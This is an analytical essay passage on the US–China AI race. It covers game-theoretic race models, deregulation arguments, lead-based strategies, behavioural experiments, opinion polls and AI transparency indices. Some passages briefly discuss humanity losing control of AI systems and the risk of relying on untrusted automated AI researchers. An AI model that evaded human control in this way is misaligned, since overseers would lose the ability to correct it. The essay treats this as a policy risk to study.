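Two countries could also stop racing. Whether they would depends on how dangerous they think the technology is. To see why, give each country a value of 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster, 0 for a rival's victory and 0.7 for a world in which both stop. If both race, each has an equal chance of finishing first. One country's choices are then worth the following:

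| Its choice | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.70 | 0 |
| Race, with a 10% risk of disaster | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Race, with a 50% risk of disaster | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With a 10 percent risk, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer the payoff from both stopping (0.70) to the payoff from both racing (0.45). This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone will not solve it. With a 50 percent risk, each country does better by matching its rival's choice. Both stopping and both racing can then last, and which one happens depends on what each country expects the other to do.

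*Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar result for companies. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each company would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals did. But if companies can't easily observe one another, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the others will give up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues that self-interest could also lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person.

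These hopeful results depend on how much people value a world without superintelligence. Someone who expects it to cure most diseases might value a pause at 0.4 instead of 0.7. That person would race even if the rival had stopped and the risk of disaster were 50 percent.

### When knowledge and safety research add to the danger

People usually assume that rivals who know more about each other behave more sensibly. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge could make them more reckless. Their formulas give these average risks for two teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5:

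| What the teams know | Risk at e = 0.5 | Risk at e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 75% |
| Only their own capability | 78% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both columns, but few real developers know so little about themselves. The last two rows are a more realistic comparison, and of those two, openness is safer when enmity is moderate.

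*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) explains why information can either raise or lower risk. States that discover they are far apart may compete less, while states that discover they are close may cut safety drastically to win. In the paper's model, public information is less risky than private information unless the race is very decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory much more likely. Believers in the dominance doctrine think the AI race is that decisive.

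Emery-Xu and colleagues note that wrong information can also be dangerous, because a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. Altman told American officials in 2017 that China had begun an AGI project. If that was false, it is the kind of claim that could cause this error.

More safety research can also backfire. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled states deciding whether to use a technology before they had learned to limit its risks. Hatz highlights their finding that investment in safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging states to deploy immature systems sooner. For example, if research cuts the chance that early deployment ends in disaster from 20 to 10 percent, but raises the chance that a state deploys early from 30 to 70 percent, the total risk rises from 6 to 7 percent. Because the research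 halves the danger of each early deployment, the total risk rises only if early deployment more than doubles. That could happen, but it's a poor reason to stop safety research.

Stafford and colleagues also found that the trailing state usually waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. This restraint is less dependable if the two states are very hostile and the trailing one is highly capable.

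Under the formula s = d/e, open research can either raise or lower risk. Publishing a training method helps others catch up. If it halves a lead (d) of 0.2 while enmity (e) stays at 0.5, the risk rises from 60 to 80 percent. But sharing discoveries may also build trust, and if it halves enmity too, the risk returns to 60 percent. The kind of information a company shares therefore matters more than the amount. News that a rival is close behind gives both sides a reason to cut corners, while proof that a rival has stopped, or has tested its model properly, makes restraint easier.

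*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain that uses openness to slow a race. The lagging country agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being first is very valuable, the bargain works only if the gap between the countries is neither too wide nor too narrow. For AI, the leader might share medical or scientific models with a country that agreed not to train the most dangerous systems. This would keep some research secret while spreading more of its benefits.

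### Do real competitors have these payoffs?

Nobody has measured e for the White House, the Chinese Communist Party or OpenAI. The 80 percent risk follows from choosing d = 0.2 and e = 1, so it is not a forecast. Researchers can use the models to compare situations, such as whether a smaller lead makes things worse, but not to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

The models also simplify the competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players who learn how to make AI safe at the same fixed rate, though it acknowledges that companies and smaller states may be in the race too. Treating each government as a single player is another simplification. Officials and outside advisers gave President Trump conflicting advice on the testing order, so it would be hard to say whose enmity the model should use.

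Another assumption in the basic formula is that safety work always slows development. Sometimes it does, because testing takes time. But businesses pay for models that follow instructions and don't delete their files, so some safety work earns money. Where it does, commercial competition could improve safety, a possibility the formula leaves out.

Researchers could test the mechanism without measuring enmity by checking whether developers shorten safety tests when a competitor gets close. If American companies did so only when the competitor was Chinese, that would be evidence that national rivalry mattered. If they did so just as much when the competitor was American, profit would be the simpler explanation.

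### Deregulating to win

In the models, competitors gain speed by giving up safety. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) questions whether a country would gain anything worthwhile by removing safety rules, arguing that the case for deregulation holds only if a lead in AI lasts, safety rules slow development enough to matter, and being first brings more security than hasty deployment destroys.

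On the first premise, Abiri relies mainly on Stanford University's AI Index. In a ranking based on users' preferences between chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap on a widely used test of general knowledge fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Both gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity.

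These figures are good evidence that leads were short in 2024. They probably exaggerate the convergence, because two models that answer nearly every question on a test correctly can't have very different scores. They also don't show what would happen if AI took over AI research, which is when supporters of a race expect small leads to grow. Abiri replies that rivals would soon steal or copy the winner's model. He says the parameters of Meta's Llama 3 leaked within days, but the article he cites is from March 2023 and concerns the original LLaMA, whereas Meta released Llama 3 openly. Theft is still a serious threat, since a thief can copy a model without rebuilding the research programme behind it.

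The evidence on the cost of rules is less convincing. In Britain, a scheme that let financial companies test products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40 percent, and companies that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the companies that were admitted and finished may have been the most promising anyway. IBM reported that better record-keeping cut by 58 percent the time it took to clear outside data for use. This shows that a company can benefit from good internal procedures, but it doesn't show that legal requirements are cheap. Abiri also admits that bad rules are expensive, citing an estimate that America's 2010 financial reforms cost banks more than $50 billion a year.

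Abiri's most relevant example is Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, whose release was held up for about six months by Chinese security checks. He uses it to show that American companies' Chinese rivals are regulated too, but it also shows that a safety review can take longer than some leads last. Anyone defending a rule therefore has to argue either that it causes little delay or that a few months' lead isn't worth protecting. Abiri mostly argues that the lead isn't worth protecting, while Executive Order 14409 relies on keeping the delay short, with a voluntary 30-day window.

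Abiri's argument is strongest on its third premise, at least for biological weapons. If models make it easier for small groups to design dangerous organisms, a country gains little by being first to release such a model, especially if anyone can download it. A country protects itself by requiring companies to test models and DNA suppliers to screen orders. Domestic rules help less against propaganda. A law that makes American companies label AI-made videos won't stop a foreign intelligence service from making unlabeled ones with its own software, although rules for social media platforms could still limit how far those videos spread.

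Removing every safety rule to win the AI race is hard to justify, because the lead may be brief and some of the rules protect the country itself. Speed may still be useful, and a government could build data centres quickly and restrict chip exports while continuing to test AI models for biological and cyber abilities.

### A lead to spend on safety

The best argument for racing, which Leopold Aschenbrenner made in a 2024 essay, is that a country with a healthy lead could use some of it to make its AI systems safe, while one with a rival close behind could not. The argument doesn't require deregulation or a permanent lead. Aschenbrenner argued that once AI automates AI research, a lead of "mere months" could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would offer China a deal. According to Amadori and colleagues,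 China would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference, and in return would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

Dario Amodei proposed a similar plan, which he called an "entente" strategy, in October 2024. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and restrict its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that cooperated. Amodei hoped that democracies could turn even a temporary advantage into a lasting one, an "eternal 1991". Under this plan, the benefits of AI would spread widely only after one side had gained enough power to set the terms.

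The formula of Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this argument. Doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 at an enmity of 0.5 reduces the risk from 60 to 20 percent, so chip controls could make AI safer if they widened the lead. But if they also convinced China that America meant to dominate it, and enmity rose from 0.5 to 1, the risk would return to 60 percent. The risk depends on the ratio of the lead to enmity, although supporters of chip controls tend to talk about the lead and opponents about enmity.

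A lead must also be long enough to be useful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* puts the chance of having made the technology safe after t years at 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the speed of learning and e is here the mathematical constant, not enmity. If one extra year gave a 50 percent chance of success, two years would give 75 percent but three months only 16 percent. Aschenbrenner could answer that automated researchers would do years of safety work in those three months. This is possible, but the leader would then have to rely on AI systems to make AI safe before knowing whether it could trust them.

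### The triple risk of a race

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) replies that a race could end in three kinds of disaster: a rival could win, the competition could start a war, or humanity could lose control of the systems the race produces.

The risk that a rival could win is a weak argument against racing, because a country that doesn't race could also lose to a rival. But it is a valid objection to anyone who treats American victory as certain.

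The risk of war is a more serious objection to Aschenbrenner's plan. Governments can't judge a rival's AI as easily as they can count its missiles, so each side in a crisis might expect to win. One side might also fear that the other was about to gain the power to destroy its nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would lead to a preventive attack soon, because many leaders still dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. If so, the risk of an attack would grow as leaders came to take superintelligence seriously. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China realising that it is losing and agreeing to negotiate, but the same realisation could persuade it to attack.

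An AI race carries a danger that older arms races lacked, the loss of control over the technology itself. A race leaves less time for safety research and makes it harder for countries to work on safety together. It may also let the least cautious developer decide how much risk everyone runs. Rendall and colleagues cite Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare such a race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. In the 2013 model, anyone who accepts that slogan has an enmity of at least 1.

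Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a leading country would use its lead to work on safety, and the events of 2026 partly support that doubt. President Trump treated America's lead as a reason not to slow down, and the order he eventually signed calls for voluntary testing. But Anthropic held back Mythos, so a developer with a lead can choose to wait. By September 2026, Amodei, who had argued for speed in 2024, was calling for a slowdown.

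As an alternative, Rendall and colleagues recommend more safety work at home and joint research with China, so that whoever builds the system first would know more about how to control it. Work by Stafford and colleagues suggests a limit to how much this would help, since shared safety methods could also encourage both sides to deploy sooner.

### A self-fulfilling fiction?

The argument for racing assumes that China is racing too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, disputes this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of China competing with the United States to reach superintelligence and dominate the world is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He argues that China has not been seeking a lasting advantage by racing to superintelligence, and that Americans could provoke it into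 doing so by insisting that it already is. He doesn't deny that the two countries compete in AI, or that an advanced system might one day give its owner such an advantage.

The claim about the present fits China's published plans, which emphasise using AI throughout the economy, but it does not fit everything Chinese companies say. Alibaba's chief executive, for example, has called AGI his company's primary objective. His statement makes it harder to call the race an almost entirely American invention, though a company's ambition is different from a state programme to dominate the world.

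Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning about provocation matters most if leaders on both sides take the dangers of superintelligence seriously. If both governments think the risk of disaster is low, each will race whatever it believes about the other, so talk makes little difference. If they think the risk is high, each would stop if the other did, but a false belief that the other is racing is enough to start a race.

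China may already have loosened some rules in response to foreign competition. Abiri notes that China dropped a broad licensing requirement from the draft of its 2023 generative AI rules but kept the security assessments. He has to infer that competition was the motive, because the government debates such changes in private. Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to want looser rules.

If China began a crash programme to build superintelligence, Aschenbrenner would say he had been right, and Ó hÉigeartaigh could say the warnings had caused it. The programme's start date would help to decide between them. It would support Aschenbrenner if China had secretly begun the programme before Americans started talking of a race, and Ó hÉigeartaigh if Chinese officials had started it after 2025 and justified it by pointing to Washington's plans.

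## Experiments and opinion surveys

Researchers can run experiments on racing and cooperation with volunteers who play for small sums of money, though not with governments. Pollsters can ask voters what they would give up to stay ahead of China. These methods show what people choose, which modellers have to assume, but few of those people will ever decide when to release a frontier model.

### A race with a £2 prize

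In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han described an online game based on the theory of AI races. They paired strangers and asked each to represent a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

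Unsafe development also paid more straight away. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 units and the Safe one 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won a further 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner, or a player who tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race:

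chance of a setback = maximum risk × (Unsafe choices ÷ rounds)

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, a player could expect to earn the following:

| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a rival who always chooses Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 units | 61 units | 109 units |
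| 60% | 59 units | 27 units | 103 units |
| 90% | 59 units | 7 units | 99 units |

The game therefore rewards being slightly less safe than the other player. Choosing Unsafe once is enough to beat a rival who never does. If both players reason this way in every round, they do badly at the two higher risk levels.

The researchers registered their predictions in advance, which keeps people from searching the data afterwards for a result that looks good. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected players' taste for gambling, measured by a choice among six coin-flip bets, to affect how often they chose Unsafe. But players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time, and their taste for gambling did not predict how often they did so.

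With the same speed advantage, the earlier race model by Han and colleagues predicts that unsafe behaviour takes over at a 60 percent risk and safe behaviour at a 90 percent risk. The players did not follow this pattern, though the rules of the game differ from those of the model. One possible reason, shown in the last column of the table, is that the first Unsafe choice in nine adds a 7 percent chance of a setback in one group and 10 percent in the other, a small difference to someone deciding what to do next.

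After seeing these results, the researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent. Its players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, which is consistent with risk deterring some people. (A caption in the paper reverses this result.) But this group played later than the others, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent and 43 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 90 percent. About a third of its recruits also failed to finish, compared with a fifth in the 60 percent risk group. Once the researchers allowed for nationality, age, sex and taste for gambling, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

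### Copying a rival and falling behind

After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 players. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had just done so. In one version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. This is plausible, since people also reciprocate in many other repeated games. But the model the researchers had planned beforehand, which lets each pair have its own general level of risk-taking, gave a much smaller estimate. If there were no real effect, an estimate at least that large would turn up by chance about 6 percent of the time, just over the usual cutoff of 5 percent.

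The evidence on falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this link was statistically significant only if the analysis included each player's first-round choice. After choosing Unsafe, however, players who were ahead seemed more likely than those behind to choose it again. This may be partly because players who keep choosing Unsafe tend to get ahead.

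The researchers also simulated players who followed four simple strategies, two of which copy the rival's last move, and reproduced the general pattern of results. The simulation fitted best when its players responded only weakly to their earnings and often changed strategy at random. Real players split their choices roughly evenly, so a simulation with a lot of randomness would come close to their results however people actually made their choices.

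These results don't show that racing makes people take risks, because every player had a rival and a prize to win. Testing the effect of the race would have required a comparison group whose members developed the technology alone or shared the prize regardless of who finished first. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this limit. The experiment also left out harm to bystanders. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, while an accident with a real AI system could hurt people who had no part in the race. And because the players represented companies, the experiment did not test whether a foreign rival makes people more reckless than a domestic one.

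### Three messages about an arms race

An older experiment tested the language of national rivalry directly. GovAI (2019), a research centre that studies AI governance, divided 2,000 American adults into four groups at random and published the results in January 2019. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions on autonomous weapons, surveillance and propaganda. The control group read nothing more. The other three groups each read one further message:

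- The nationalist message argued that America should invest more to stay ahead, and quoted a leaked government memo comparing China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk message warned that the two countries might deploy military AI that they could not control, and quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war.
- The common-humanity message repeated that warning word for word but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said AI could be a disaster for civilisation or a force for good.

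All participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

| Message | Invest more in military AI: agree / disagree | Cooperate with China: agree / disagree |
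|---|---|---|
| None | 49% / 14% | 49% / 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% / 17% | 46% / 19% |
| War risk | 46% / 20% | 50% / 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% / 13% | 51% / 15% |

In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, only the war-risk message had a clear effect. It lowered average agreement with military investment by about 0.17 points on a scale from −2 to 2, which the paper reports as a 27 percent reduction. The share of people who agreed fell only from 49 to 46 percent.

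Even this effect may be due to chance. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 percent threshold would be 26 percent. It is also odd that the common-humanity message did not reduce support for military spending, since most of its text was identical. Perhaps Hawking's hopeful ending offset the warning, or Musk's mention of a world war caused the whole effect.

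The nationalist message did not increase support for military investment. However, the control group had also read about an arms race, and the two statements then reminded everyone of it, one by mentioning the danger of falling behind China and the other by mentioning the dangers of the race. The experiment therefore shows only that a few more sentences add little once people are already thinking in terms of a race. Testing whether talk of a race affects public opinion would require a control group that read about AI without any mention of China.

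### Later tests of the China argument

America's New Majority Project, a polling project, asked voters whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as fast as possible or policies that set limits, then asked again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for the fastest development rose by 14 points, to 33 percent, while 50 percent still wanted limits. The argument seems to have moved about one voter in seven, but because the same people answered twice, some may have changed their answer simply because the pollster had just given them a reason to. A separate group that answered the second question without hearing about China would have shown how much of the shift was due to the argument.

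Public support for military AI may depend more on people's general opinion of AI than on what they think about foreign rivals. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, about six military uses of AI. The best predictor of support was a belief that AI brings benefits, followed by hawkishness, a readiness to use military force in disputes between countries. In every country, people were least willing to accept weapons that kill without human control.

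Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw AI as risky were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what they had expected. They suggest that some respondents think their own side needs a technology if it is dangerous. If so, warnings about AI can speed up a race as well as slow it, and fear may not make countries cooperate. However, the survey shows only a correlation between the two attitudes, not that one causes the other.

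None of these experiments tested the effect of describing AI as national infrastructure. The closest evidence is an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll from early 2026, in which 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21 percent supported them. An experiment could easily test whether support rises when officials call data centres critical national infrastructure, and the result would be useful to governments that rely on that label to win over local residents.

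### Choosing between imaginary laws

A *conjoint experiment* makes people choose between whole packages, so that getting one thing they like may mean giving up another. This is more informative than asking them whether they want AI to be safe, because nearly everyone will say yes. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States.

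Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in whether they would strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology companies would write them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. A computer set these features at random, so the researchers could work out how much each one mattered by comparing how often people picked proposals with and without it.

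Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap understates the preference, because in 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same aim and the choice had to depend on something else. In the remaining pairs, the arithmetic implies that people picked the safety proposal about 60 percent of the time and the innovation proposal about 40 percent. The preferences for government over company rules and for international over national ones were only about a quarter as large as the preference for safety.

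The differences between countries are more relevant to rivalry. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and not statistically significant in China. The Chinese preferred national rules, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries preferred international rules. This is what we would expect if people in the two leading AI powers were reluctant to constrain their own country. Size could also explain it, since people in large countries may trust their own government to set the rules for everyone. We can't tell which explanation is right from only two countries.

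The proposals did not mention China, America or an AI race. Lundgren and Tallberg described AI's benefits and risks at similar length beforehand, but "people's safety against AI harms" still sounds more personal than "technological innovation in AI". Some people might have chosen differently if the proposals had described the second aim as keeping their country ahead of a rival, as politicians usually do.

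### Wanting to lead and wanting rules

Polls that ask Americans about U.S. leadership in AI by itself find plenty of support for it. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes RAND's survey of 2,000 people in the spring of 2025. On a scale from 0 to 10, 37 percent gave American leadership in AI a 10, and 72 percent gave it at least a 6. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead, and another 34 percent called it somewhat important.

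The RAND and Pew polls, taken a year apart, found roughly similar levels of enthusiasm, even though RAND reported 72 percent and Pew 43 percent. RAND's figure includes people who answered 6 out of 10, which is closer to "somewhat important" than to "very important". Adding Pew's middle group brings its figure to 77 percent.

RAND concludes that the public appears to regard winning the AI race as a top national priority. Its survey can't establish this, because respondents could call AI important without ranking it against other priorities or giving anything up for it.

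When a question presents a trade-off, most people choose caution. In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules for AI and keeping America's lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, and more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. Yet in the company's March 2025 survey, a majority had supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development.

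*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a survey that Gallup carried out for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt. In the survey, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down, and 79 percent said it was important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since the same people answered both questions, at least 59 percent (80 + 79 − 100) must have held both views.

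People can consistently hold both views, just as voters say they want both low taxes and good schools unless they are asked to choose. Some may think that safe products will help America to lead, and so see no conflict. In the 2019 experiment, people's views on military investment were also almost uncorrelated with their views on cooperation with China (the correlation was −0.05).

The polls don't measure how large a lag people would accept. A voter might accept being three months behind China in return for proper safety tests, but not three years, and the bare phrase "even if it means falling behind" doesn't distinguish between the two.

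People who think America is losing don't necessarily want to speed up either. Only 12 percent of the adults in the Pew Research Center survey thought the United States was ahead of China in AI, while 36 percent thought China was ahead and a third weren't sure. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* also reports on a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and in 11 of them a clear majority thought China was ahead. American voters aren't demanding fewer rules, which suggests that falling behind doesn't make ordinary people reckless, as the race game might lead us to expect it would.

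### How the question shapes the answer

The size of the majority for caution depends heavily on the alternative the pollster offers. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll that asked about careful development and rapid development. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters about mandatory safety standards in June 2026 (AIPI, 2026).

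| Poll | Cautious option | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Keep safety and data rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| AIPI | Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Balara | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
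| America's New Majority Project | Limits on AI development | Develop AI as fast as possible, after considering the threat from China | 50% to 33% |

The alternative gets the most support in the two polls that mention China. The comparison is rough, because the polls have different dates and samples, and the Fox News figures include almost no one who is unsure. But the pattern fits the before-and-after test, in which thinking about China changed some voters' views and left more of them in favour of limits.

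AIPI also shows how a pollster can make an extreme policy look popular by limiting the alternatives. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63 percent of voters chose a ban on more powerful AI. When they could choose mandatory standards instead, only 21 percent chose the ban. An activist who supports a ban and a lobbyist who opposes it could each truthfully cite one of these results.

Support for international cooperation also depends on how the question is worded. In May 2026, Fox News (2026) found voters split 51 to 49 percent on whether to coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently, which matches the lack of a clear American preference in the conjoint study. In the Gallup survey, however, only 14 percent wanted America to develop AI on its own. That question was about developing AI rather than regulating it, and it offered partnership with "allies and friendly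 countries" as an option. People evidently prefer working with friendly countries to working with foreign countries in general, which would make it harder to win public support for an agreement with China.

Poll sponsors choose the questions and often decide which answers to publicise. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and other creative workers whose jobs AI threatens, commissioned a poll in March 2026. Jones (2026) reports in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that protecting copyright was among the most bipartisan causes in the country and more popular than leading China in technology. People could have both, so the result doesn't show that they would give up the lead to protect copyright.

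A poll whose sponsor has an interest in the result can still be informative, but its question needs careful reading. Gallup's finding that 80 percent of the public would accept slower development to maintain rules is more convincing because the poll's sponsor exists to help America compete in technology and had little reason to want that result. The question was still slanted, because "maintaining" rules sounds moderate. It also combined AI safety with data security, and Gallup didn't ask respondents which rules they had in mind. Polls by a conservative broadcaster, a pro-regulation think tank and a think tank worried about China all find that more people favor caution, so the direction of public opinion is fairly certain, though its strength is not.

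### The people who decide

The players in the race game were mostly in their twenties and thirties and stood to win a few pounds. A chief executive who delays a model may lose billions in sales, and a president who does so may be blamed for a military disadvantage. Larger stakes could make these leaders more careful than the players or more reckless, and the game doesn't show which. Leaders also have advisers who want particular decisions, and information that players and voters lack, including classified reports on China's capabilities.

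Some survey evidence suggests that senior officials and executives would favour speed more than the public does. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high incomes, good educations and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than other respondents. In the Pew Research Center survey, American leadership mattered most to men, graduates, Republicans and people over 65. Half of men called it extremely or very important, compared with 36 percent of women, and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to say so as adults under 30. Senior officials and executives are more likely than voters to be older, male and highly educated. But well-paid managers who answer an online survey may not share the views of people who run the Pentagon or an AI company.

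The argument about China also seems to work better on officials in Washington than on the public. The researcher Samm Sacks told Transformer that officials know you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The same argument swayed one in seven voters. If both are right, polls are a poor guide to what governments will do, because politicians can keep citing the race as long as voters don't punish them for it. President Trump cited America's lead when he called off the signing of the testing order in May 2026, while large majorities in polls wanted compulsory rules.

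A better experiment would recruit congressional staff, military officers and managers at AI companies. It could ask them all whether to delay a release for safety tests, telling half that the nearest competitor is Chinese and half that it is American.

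## Measures of openness: publication, model weights and shared research

Researchers can measure how open AI companies are by counting what they share. Openness has at least four parts: publishing papers, releasing model weights (the trained parameters), disclosing how a model was built and tested, and doing research with people in other countries. A company can be open in one way and secretive in another. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek lets anyone download its models but discloses little about its training data.

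### From GPT-2 to secret methods

OpenAI released its first language model, GPT-1, with its code and weights. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

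This is what we would expect if fear of misuse was the motive. OpenAI worried about a particular ability, held back the version in which it was strongest, and released that version when the harm did not appear. But OpenAI had little to lose by releasing it, because it was not selling GPT-2 and two young researchers from Brown University had published their own copy of the full model in August. Ten days after the full release, OpenAI signed the tax return that dropped its promise to share openly.

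*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes how, from GPT-3 onwards, OpenAI and much of the industry kept model weights and training methods secret, and how some observers noticed that the secrecy began when models became economically useful. In March 2023 OpenAI left the model's size, data and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason, though he expected that to change.

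Google made a similar change in February 2023, when, according to the Washington Post, it told its AI researchers that they could publish papers only after the company had turned the work into products. The newspaper linked the decision to ChatGPT, which an American competitor had built on a design that Google's researchers published in 2017. A company worried mainly about China would have had little reason to allow publication once its product was on sale, so the chip controls introduced four months earlier were probably not the main reason for the change.

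Corporate secrecy in AI research is hard to measure by counting papers. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) analysed 11 years of papers from five leading AI conferences and found that researchers had got better at documenting their experiments, although progress has plateaued. The study suggests that companies may have become more reluctant to publish the work closest to their products. Its data can't confirm this, because conferences only receive the papers people choose to submit, and a company that documents those papers well could still withhold its most valuable method.

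### Three editions of a transparency index

The best measure of disclosure is an annual index led by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Of the 100 questions, 34 concern the data, computing and labour that go into a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 how people use it.

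| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies wrote reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies wrote reports, and researchers searched for the other six |

Much of companies' apparent opening up in 2024 and closing again in 2025, as measured by average scores, comes from the index itself. In 2025, only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and many of the others became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now has to list the abilities it deliberately trained. The 2024 average was also high because companies used their reports to publish new information, covering 16.6 questions on average.

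The choice of companies matters too. The 2025 edition added DeepSeek (32 points), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and the image company Midjourney (14), which score 86 between them. Without these four, the average is

(13 × 40.69 − 86) ÷ 9 ≈ 49

The same nine companies averaged about 55 in 2024, so their average fell by about 6 points rather than 17. Stricter questions could explain a drop of that size.

The drop in participation is a clearer sign of declining openness. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74 percent a year earlier. Some individual scores also fell too far for the new questions alone to explain. Meta's dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and OpenAI's fell by 14 points, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost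 six or fewer. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI went from the two most transparent in 2023 to the two least transparent in 2025.

### What companies leave out

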